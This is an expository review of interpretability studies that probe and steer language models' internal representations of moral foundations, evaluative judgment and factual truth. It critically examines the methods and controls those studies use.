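A single direction from bad to good can't distinguish cruelty from treason. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. It predicts that care and fairness go together because they protect individuals, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity go together because they bind people into groups. One rival account explains every moral judgement as a response to perceived harm, and Hämmerl and colleagues note that critics have called the theory's choice of foundations contrived. The theory is useful for probing because psychologists have already produced short scenarios, questionnaires and labelled texts for each foundation.

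Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used all three in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were their instruction-tuned versions.

The researchers started with published one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style and experts reviewed them, which gave over 200 scenarios per moral foundation. As a control, the researchers used another set describing breaches of convention that aren't moral wrongs. At each layer, they defined a foundation's direction as the difference between the model's mean activations for the moral violations and for the breaches of convention.

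The moral scenarios were not generally worded more negatively than the conventional ones. On a standard sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the loyalty scenarios averaged 0.21, the authority scenarios −0.19 and the conventional ones 0.01. It is therefore unlikely that all five directions measure only unpleasantness, but wording could still help to separate one foundation from another.

The main test used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. Yu and colleagues scored each post along a foundation's direction and compared posts about that foundation with a baseline group. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the posts about the foundation tended to score higher. This is a much harder test than using held-out scenarios from the original set, because the posts are longer, messier and written by other people for other reasons.

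The separation is real but weak. Yu and colleagues measure it as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, so even the largest difference between the groups was smaller than the typical spread among posts of the same kind.

AUC, which an earlier section called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen moral post scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post. If two moral posts score 2 and 5 and two baseline posts score 1 and 4, the moral post scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and every combination was above 0.55. The median across the base models was 0.611 for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.562 for loyalty, the worst. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the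 best distance of 0.71 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the separation. For each combination, Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest separation, after excluding layers where the moral posts scored lower than the baseline. Some models had many such layers. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of cases across layers and foundations, compared with 4% after instruction tuning. With dozens of layers to choose from, a random direction would also show some separation at its best layer. Yu and colleagues did not compare their results on this test with random directions or word counts, so it's hard to say how much of an AUC of 0.56 would remain after accounting for them.

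### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They gave each model a moral questionnaire with a five-point scale and computed its average rating from the probabilities it assigned to the five answers. Then they pushed the hidden state along a foundation's direction, by up to 20% of the hidden state's usual length, to see whether the ratings for that foundation rose. Pushing the other way should lower them.

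For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, there was a layer where the rating rose almost linearly with the strength of the push. Pushing lowered scores on a standard exam of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked. In 17 of 20 cases, pushing along the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to a foundation's direction had a larger effect than pushing along the direction itself.

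The figure of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a combination counted as a success if any layer qualified. Yu and colleagues tried every layer, kept those where the response rose in a nearly straight line with the size of the push, and chose the steepest. A small push in almost any direction will shift a network's output up or down, roughly in proportion to the size of the push. A random direction might well qualify at one layer out of 32 or 80, and the study did not test random directions. A push that made the model agree more with every statement would also have counted.

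The shifts could also be small. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope was 0.41 in the base model and 1.42 in the instruction-tuned one. The strongest push, 0.20, would therefore produce shifts of about 0.08 and 0.28 points, respectively, on the five-point scale.

A second experiment addresses some of these problems. Yu and colleagues took the direction from authority to care, chose a layer using the moral questionnaire, and then tested the models on a different questionnaire about general values. According to psychological research, a push towards care should raise the ratings for benevolence and for concern for all people, and lower those for tradition and conformity. The ratings moved as predicted in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected from a random direction. Because the layer was already fixed and the scoring corrected for a general tendency to agree, this is better evidence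 than the earlier result of 68 out of 70.

The evidence is still not conclusive. The outcomes overlap because some are averages of others, and models tended to get them all right or nearly all wrong. Eight of the 14 models got all six value outcomes right, while the base version of Mistral got none. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models, although the paper's main text reports that steering produced the expected shifts in ideology.

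### More than parrots?

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models have structured moral geometries and are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language." The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and describes a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

The results count against the idea that language models are parrots, if a parrot is a system with no stable internal organisation. Directions from tidy scenarios carry over, though weakly, to Reddit posts, even in base models. But a system could be highly organised without any reference to meaning. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors, for example, held a rough map of the world. People write about betrayal, pollution and disobedience with different words, so a system that only tracks words would probably separate these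 topics too.

The sparse autoencoder features suggest that subject matter plays a large part in these directions. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 describe the features closest to each foundation's direction, and human experts checked the descriptions. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one care feature responds to graphic accounts of extreme suffering, which seems right. But other features respond to topics that come up near a moral concern and are not themselves right or wrong. An authority feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and a fairness feature responds to discussions of how strong the evidence from medical studies is.

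A fairer test of the parrot hypothesis would hold the topic fixed and change only the moral content, as minimal pairs do.

### Six directions with something in common

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used pairs that matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. The paper studied three base models from the OLMo family, whose developers also publish copies saved during training.

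Linear probes separated the moral sentences from the neutral ones almost perfectly, even in the first layer, where a model has done little more than look up the words. But with only 16 test sentences per foundation, a probe with a true accuracy of about 79% could still get a perfect score. Reblitz-Richardson therefore puts little weight on accuracy and looks instead at the angles between the six probes' directions.

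The cosine of the angle between two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. For (3,0) and (3,4), it is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. It is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

In the smallest model, the six probe directions were mostly distinct but shared a component. The average cosine between them was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. It would be close to 1 if all six probes detected a single feature for moral content, and close to 0 if the model represented the foundations as unrelated.

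A shared component could be an artefact of comparing loaded sentences with bland ones. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral properties: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. When non-moral probes all used the same set of neutral sentences, instead of each having its own matched ones, the average rose to 0.53. The choice of neutral sentences can therefore create a shared component, but using matched pairs largely avoids this problem.

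The comparison doesn't show that the shared component is moral. Betrayal, cruelty and desecration are all upsetting to read about, which could explain what they share, whereas there is no reason to expect tense and topic to share anything. A better comparison would use six kinds of upsetting event that nobody is to blame for, such as illness, storms and bereavement. Reblitz-Richardson says the main missing control is one for emotional content.

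The small, machine-written dataset also limits these results. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions would have fitted the data perfectly. Refitting the probes on resampled pairs gave fairly stable directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals from the middle layers onwards. But resampling can't reveal writing habits common to all of Claude's sentences.

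Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from 30 of the published, human-written scenarios, five per foundation, and compared them with directions from the Claude pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model. The two care directions had a cosine of 0.19 and the two authority directions 0.07. Directions for *different* foundations within the Claude dataset, computed by the same method, had an average cosine of 0.41. Some drop is expected because the layers differ and an average of five scenarios is noisy, but a direction still seems to depend at least as much on who wrote the sentences as on which foundation they illustrate.

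The foundations also don't dominate the model's representation of moral text. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral sentences' hidden states without using labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations. The best agreement was 0.032, on a scale where chance gives about 0 and a perfect match gives 1. Someone who didn't already know the theory would not discover it from these clusters, even though supervised probes can find the foundations.

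### The grouping that the theory predicts

Moral Foundations Theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the directions for foundations in the same group were more alike than the directions for foundations in different groups, and found no evidence that they were.

The test could not have reached statistical significance, whatever the data. It compares the theory's grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations from six, but choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same division as choosing the other three, so there are only 10 divisions. The p-value is the share of these 10 that fit the data at least as well as the theory's. Even if the theory's division fitted best, the p-value would be 0.10, above the usual threshold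 of 0.05.

The values in the smallest model ran from 0.40 to 0.80, so at least three other divisions did better at every layer. This is weak evidence against the grouping, but the test could have missed a small effect.

Yu and colleagues examined the same question by measuring how well each pair of foundations could be told apart on the Reddit posts. They write in their abstract that the models distinguish the foundations in a way that agrees with human judgement, but they report in an appendix that the predicted grouping doesn't appear.

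| | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, smallest OLMo model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted grouping | Not found | Not found |
| Loyalty and authority | Almost indistinguishable in every model | Most similar pair at layer 7 |
| Fairness | Closer to authority than to care in 12 models | Slightly closer to authority than to care at layer 7 |
| Sanctity | Far from the other foundations in 12 models | In the same cluster as care at 10 of 16 layers |

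The two papers therefore agree on the main point and on loyalty, authority and fairness, but they differ on sanctity. Their results may still be compatible, since one study measures how well Reddit posts separate and the other measures angles between probes. A clustering algorithm also has to put every foundation in a group, and it may join care to sanctity because neither fits well with the rest.

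Yu and colleagues also conclude that models separate morality into several "irreducible" dimensions and so support moral foundations theory over accounts based on harm alone. The results for loyalty and authority fit this conclusion less well, because the distance between these two foundations was only 0.06 to 0.27 across the 14 models. Three clusters, with care and sanctity at the edges and the other three foundations in the middle, would describe the data better than five separate dimensions.

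These results don't show that the models represent moral concepts incorrectly. Yu and colleagues cite research in which the predicted grouping also varied between human societies, and fairness sometimes fell outside the group it was predicted to share with care. A model that failed to reproduce the grouping might be reflecting its training text accurately.

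## Are the parts that produce moral verdicts specific to morality?

Directions for care or authority show that a model can tell moral topics apart, but not how it reaches a verdict on a particular act. Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" rather than "wrong". Researchers can find attention heads that move this answer, and it is tempting to call them moral heads. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that the prompt is about a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head could respond to any of these, and each possibility predicts a different pattern:

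- A head that responds to moral content should matter more for a theft than for a rude remark, whether or not the prompt says "morally".
- A head that responds to judgment by any norm should matter equally for a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.
- A head that responds to the word should matter for any prompt containing "morally" and hardly at all for prompts without it.

### Pairs that differ by one standard

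To test whether the parts that produce moral verdicts are specific to morality, Liga and colleagues needed prompts that require the same kind of judgment about something else. They used pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, that differ in one to three tokens.

| Standard | Pairs | Example phrase | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
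| Prudential | 37 | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | 22 | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | 24 | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Epistemic | 24 | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

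A language model drafted the phrases, and five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. The table includes the 227 pairs for which at least four raters picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the 107 pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

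Every phrase appeared in two prompts, one ending "is morally" and the other ending "is". Two opening sentences called a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire bad, which encouraged the models to continue with a word of praise or blame. The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models and the other seven were their instruction-tuned versions. Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each outcome before running any model on these pairs.

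### One pair, one head

Each answer's score is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "bad". A model's preference on a pair is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

They used activation patching, illustrated in the first section with the capitals of France and Germany, to measure what a head contributes. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

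In the crying child example, suppose the model scores comforting at 0.4 and mocking at −0.6, so its preference for comforting is 1.0. The researchers save one head's output from the run on "Comforting". They then run the model on "Mocking", replacing that head's output at each token position with the saved one. This works because both versions have the same number of tokens. If the score for mocking rises from −0.6 to −0.5, the head's effect on this pair is 0.1. They repeat this for every other head, one at a time.

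Suppose the model has three heads, with effects of 0.10, −0.06 and 0.04. Ignoring the signs, these add up to 0.20. Each head's share is its part of that total:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads.

The three shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the effects on an etiquette pair are 0.05, −0.03 and 0.02. Each head has half the effect it had before, but the shares are the same. Someone comparing the raw effects would conclude that all three heads are selective for morality, even though their relative contributions haven't changed.

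### Three ways to find moral heads by mistake

Something similar happened in an earlier search, which compared 73 moral pairs with 32 descriptive controls. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on the moral pairs. But the average effect across all heads was also 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on the controls, so the test was mostly detecting a difference between the two sets of prompts. Comparing each head's share of the total effect removes that difference.

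The controls also differed from the moral pairs in form, ending in phrases such as "is typically" and using their own answer words, like "warm" and "cool" for the weather. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio of average effects fell from 2.25 to 1.03. Most of the apparent response to morality had therefore come from non-moral differences between the moral pairs and the original controls.

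The remaining mistake is to test heads on the pairs used to select them. Each head's share varies a little between any two sets of prompts. Even with the same ending on every prompt, 210 of the 512 heads had a larger share on the original moral pairs than on the pairs about other norms. Heads selected for a high share on one set will have it partly by chance, so they will tend to look specific to that set. Liga and colleagues therefore kept the ten heads per model that the original search had ranked highest, which they call the located heads, and tested them only on the new pairs.

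### The same heads judge manners and mistakes

If the located heads were specific to morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. Liga and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two shares and averaged it over the 14 models. They had decided beforehand to treat a ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 as no meaningful difference.

| | Prompt ends "is morally" | Prompt ends "is" |
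|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs ÷ share on other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 97.5% confidence interval | 0.92 to 1.07 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Preference lost on moral pairs without these heads | 23% | 18% |
| Preference lost on other norms without these heads | 28% | 21% |

The heads play the same role in judging a rude guest or a careless camper as in judging cruelty. Their role does not depend on the word "morally", since they still carried four to five times as large a share as ten randomly chosen heads when the word was left out. The pooled ratios are more certain than those for single models, which ranged from 0.70 to 1.22 across the two prompts and were often too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

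The lower half of the table shows the results of a different intervention, in which Liga and colleagues replaced the output of the ten heads with its average over all prompts, removing any information about the specific phrase. Doing this to ten random heads removed about 1% of the preference. The located heads are therefore needed, at least as much for other norms as for moral ones, but they are not the whole mechanism.

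To check whether the original search had found the wrong heads, Liga and colleagues chose another ten using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. They also ran the reverse test, choosing heads on pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favored moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and the heads chosen on other norms favored those by 1.01. Without the word, the figures were 0.99 and 1.12. They found no group of heads that specialises in morality in either comparison.

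The circuit may not be specific to norms. Its share was about a fifth larger for pairs about norms than for descriptive pairs, but all the descriptive phrases were about things, such as harvests and strawberries. So Liga and colleagues wrote more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has behaved well or badly, such as winning or losing a village raffle. In prompts without the word "morally", the circuit's share was the same for these pairs as for the pairs about norms. In prompts with the word, it was about halfway between its share for norms and its share for things. "Evaluation circuit" is a better name than "moral circuit", since much the same heads contribute whether someone has behaved badly or had bad luck.

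Another test used 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of short first-person statements that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. In one, the narrator trains an enormous dog to shake hands, and in another, the narrator smothers a crying baby. Removing the located heads reduced the difference between the two groups' average scores by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The order of the scenarios changed much less. With the "morally" prompt, the median AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, so the models still usually ranked acceptable acts above unacceptable ones. The reduced difference shows that the heads matter beyond the researchers' own phrases, but because every scenario is moral, it can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

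The result is weaker when the answer isn't a word of praise or blame. Liga and colleagues also had each model choose between the two versions of a phrase, labelled A and B. Removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in 7 for pairs about other norms.

### One direction for better and worse

Steering also affected more than moral phrases. Liga and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for the worse versions from the average for the better ones, using half of the moral pairs and half of the pairs about other norms. Adding this difference to the model's hidden state on the remaining pairs raised the score for every kind of phrase, including the descriptive ones, in all 14 models. Directions computed from moral pairs alone were similar to those computed from other norms alone, with cosines of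 0.72 to 0.94.

This affects how to interpret the steering experiments in the previous section. If steering a model along a direction makes its moral verdicts harsher, it may be making all its verdicts harsher, including nonmoral ones such as those about harvests. A researcher who measured only the moral verdicts would not notice.

### Features that follow the word

The first section imagined a probe that seemed to detect harm but really detected the word "morally". Liga and colleagues found real examples of this among sparse autoencoder features. They searched 14 dictionaries of features, from seven of the models, for those that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, and found 37 to 222 in each dictionary.

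They then swapped the endings. In one dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B, the selected features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral phrases followed by "is morally". The average fell to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". On neutral phrases, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "is morally" replaced their usual ending. The features were responding mostly to how the prompt ended.

The new pairs confirmed this for all 14 dictionaries. With "morally" at the end, the features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. A remark about a good harvest therefore activates them nearly as strongly as a description of cruelty when both are followed by "morally". The features were about four fifths as active with "ethically" as with "morally", half as active with "socially" and a third as active with "logically". Putting "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had almost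 no effect, so their activity depends on the word at the position where the researchers measured it.

The models may still have internal features for moral content. The dictionaries reproduced each hidden state fairly well but missed most of the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 dictionaries estimated that difference less accurately than a guess of no difference. Smaller sets of features, selected by comparing moral pairs with other norms under the same ending, mostly responded more strongly to moral content.

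### The models can still tell which standard applies

The models distinguish cruelty from bad manners despite the shared circuit. Liga and colleagues gave them phrases followed by "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for different standards, such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "beauty" and "evidence". After five example sentences, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76%.

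The models' hidden states distinguish moral norms from other norms even when the prompt doesn't mention morality. Liga and colleagues tested the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters using a Jacobian lens, which approximates a model's remaining layers with a linear function to estimate which words a hidden state is leading towards. On prompts ending in "is", the probability the lens gave to moral words separated moral pairs from other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer. Removing the direction for moral words, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The effect on other pairs was smaller or absent.

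Information that a matter is moral therefore contributes to the verdict, but only a little. The located heads show that what a probe can decode from a component can differ from what the component does. A linear classifier identified the standard from their output 83% of the time, but it did just as well on the output of ten random heads, and the located heads accounted for about the same share of the effect whatever the standard was.

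Topic might explain some of this, because moral phrases mention children and theft more often than phrases about hedges do. To hold the topic fixed, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 "twins", each made of two pairs that share a scenario but differ in who is at risk. In one example, the moral pair is about a driver who doesn't fasten a child's seatbelt before driving off, and the prudential pair is about a driver who doesn't fasten their own. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral pair the higher moral score about 90% of the time, so it had learned more than the topic.

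Individual neurons looked less specific to morality under the same test. In four Llama models, switching off a few hundred neurons chosen for responding differently to moral pairs had lowered the moral preference by 5 to 9% and left other preferences nearly unchanged. But on the twins, switching off the same neurons had almost the same effect on both versions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the preference fell by 5.9% for the moral twin and 5.4% for the prudential one. These neurons seem to respond more to the kind of danger a phrase describes than to who would suffer from it.

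### Do people have separate machinery for moral judgment?

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a moral circuit, and if people don't, it would be odd to fault a language model for lacking one. Elliot Turiel has argued since the 1970s that moral judgment is a separate domain from judgment about social convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he tested this by describing a misdeed to a child and asking whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or another time.

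Children usually said that hitting another child would be wrong everywhere, with or without a rule, because it hurts. They said that calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children made this distinction by age four, which was strong evidence against earlier theories that young children treat all rules alike.

Turiel also held that moral judgments concern harm, justice and rights, but this claim has been disputed more. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated it as a moral offence for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that they believed it would harm the father by keeping his soul from salvation. Jonathan Haidt then used stories meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked people directly whether anyone was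 hurt. Many still treated the acts as moral violations, especially people of lower social status. Later studies of adult wrongs such as slavery and whipping found that answers to Turiel's questions don't always follow the pattern he predicted, though other researchers dispute the methods. The encyclopedia calls it an open question whether that pattern identifies a natural kind of judgment.

The rival view is that moral judgment is one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. Liga and colleagues attribute versions of this view to Haidt and to Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris surveys work that has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment and that no single identifiable process produces it.

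Brain imaging has not settled whether moral judgement has its own specialised processing. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, showed people pairs of pictures and had them choose either the one with the worse moral violation or the one that covered more of the background. The same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds of choice, but the brain activity that tracked how closely matched the two options were differed between them. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for specialised moral processing. However, they compared moral judgement with judging a picture's size, so the difference could equally reflect judging conduct of any kind, or thinking about people at all. Distinguishing these explanations would require something like Liga and colleagues' pairs about manners and prudence.

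If the general view is right, we would expect language models to have a shared circuit, but finding one doesn't refute a domain view of the models. The children Turiel studied also said that breaking a classroom rule was wrong, and they separated morality from convention only when asked whether permission would make a difference. In their main prompts, Liga and colleagues ask the model for a good or bad word, which doesn't distinguish morality from manners. Their score also counts "wrong", "immoral", "bad" and "terrible" together, so it would miss a component that selected "wrong" for a theft and "bad" for a lost raffle ticket.

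The prompts were also very short, and the instruction-tuned models received them as plain text to continue, not as questions in a chat. A model with more than 14 billion parameters, or one that reasons at length before it answers, might apply the moral standard at a stage these experiments did not examine. A closer test of Turiel's idea would be to patch the same heads while a model answers whether hitting a child would still be wrong at a school that allowed it.

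## Do models represent truth and honesty?

Factual statements are easier to study than moral ones because researchers can look up the answers, but it isn't obvious what a probe for truth detects. Suppose a model falsely says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have learned the wrong city, or it may have learned the right one and be following an instruction to deceive. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true.

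| City the model has learned | City it names | Statement is true | Model treats it as true | Model is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns match because the model is making the statements itself. When it processes somebody else's sentence, it can treat the sentence as false without being dishonest. Most datasets contain few cases like the second and fourth rows, so a probe could track any of these properties and get nearly the same score.

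### Searching for truth without labels

People can mislabel statements, and they can't label those whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms:

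consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The confidence term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
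| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. That is 0.85 in the third row, which means yes, and 0.15 in the fourth, which means no. The two rows have the same total, so a probe that is always wrong scores as well in training as one that is always right. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy both with its answers as given and with them reversed, and used the higher figure.

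A probe could also reach a total of zero by giving 1 to every version that ends in "Yes" and 0 to every version that ends in "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No".

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested whether putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt would make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model at least, the probe had found something other than the answer the model was about to give.

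The method did much worse in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which tested it on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using pairs of simple sentences such as a scientific fact and its negation. Training loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%, where 50% is the lowest score possible. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages was meant to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when the subtraction works, the most prominent remaining difference between the two versions may not be knowledge.

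Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that consistency alone could single out truth, because popular belief, for example, has much the same structure. If most people believe a statement, they don't believe its negation, so a probe for popular belief would also do well on both terms.

### Probes that fail on "not"

They found a similar weakness in probes trained with labels. Following Azaria and Mitchell's method, they trained small neural networks on true and false sentences about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were 37 to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

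A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, since each of its correct answers would become wrong. The actual scores lie between 18% and chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training probes on more varied sentences would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would score well on such data but fail on true statements that few people believe.

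### True and false cities

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered with cleaner data and simpler probes. They used short, uncontroversial sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To find where Llama 2 might store whether a sentence is true, they had it label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and replaced its hidden states one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. The states that affected the model's answer were those over the city's name, those over the end of the sentence, and those just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the states over the end of the sentence.

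In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the probes worked well on subjects they had not been trained on. Probes trained only on sentences comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on sentences translating Spanish words. The two kinds of sentence share almost no vocabulary, so the probes probably did not rely on particular words.

The truth probes might still have measured how likely a sentence is, because true sentences are often more predictable. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where likely sentences tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives France a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated sentences about cities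 and −0.89 for negated translations.

They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They added the truth direction to the model's internal states for a false sentence and measured how far the model moved towards calling it true. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true sentences and −0.4 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false sentences to 0.45, the score is 0.85, because the average has moved 85% of the way from −0.4 to 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that the model was as confident that the false sentences were true as it normally is for true ones. The table gives results for sentences about Spanish words.

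| Training data and type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities with negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The last row weakens the result, because pushing along a direction for likely text had much of the same effect, even though probes trained on such text were poor at telling true from false. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the sentences about Spanish words, so the negated sentences would have been a better dataset for separating them. The strongest evidence for a truth direction is therefore the probes' success on new subjects, and the interventions are weaker support. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish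 truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### Truth and polarity

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failures on negated sentences. They found that models separate true from false sentences along two directions. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity s be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The first direction marks truth in general, so it tracks t. The second tracks the product ts, so it switches sign between affirmative and negated sentences.

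| Sentence | t | s | t × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product t × s is 1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, whether it affirms or denies the link between them. The polarity-sensitive direction could therefore reflect only which words belong together. In affirmative sentences t and t × s are identical, so training a probe only on those sentences cannot separate the two.

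Suppose the hidden state contains t × g + t × s × q, where g is the general direction, with length a, and q is the polarity-sensitive one, at right angles to it, with length b. True and false affirmative sentences then separate along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. The cosine between those two directions is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

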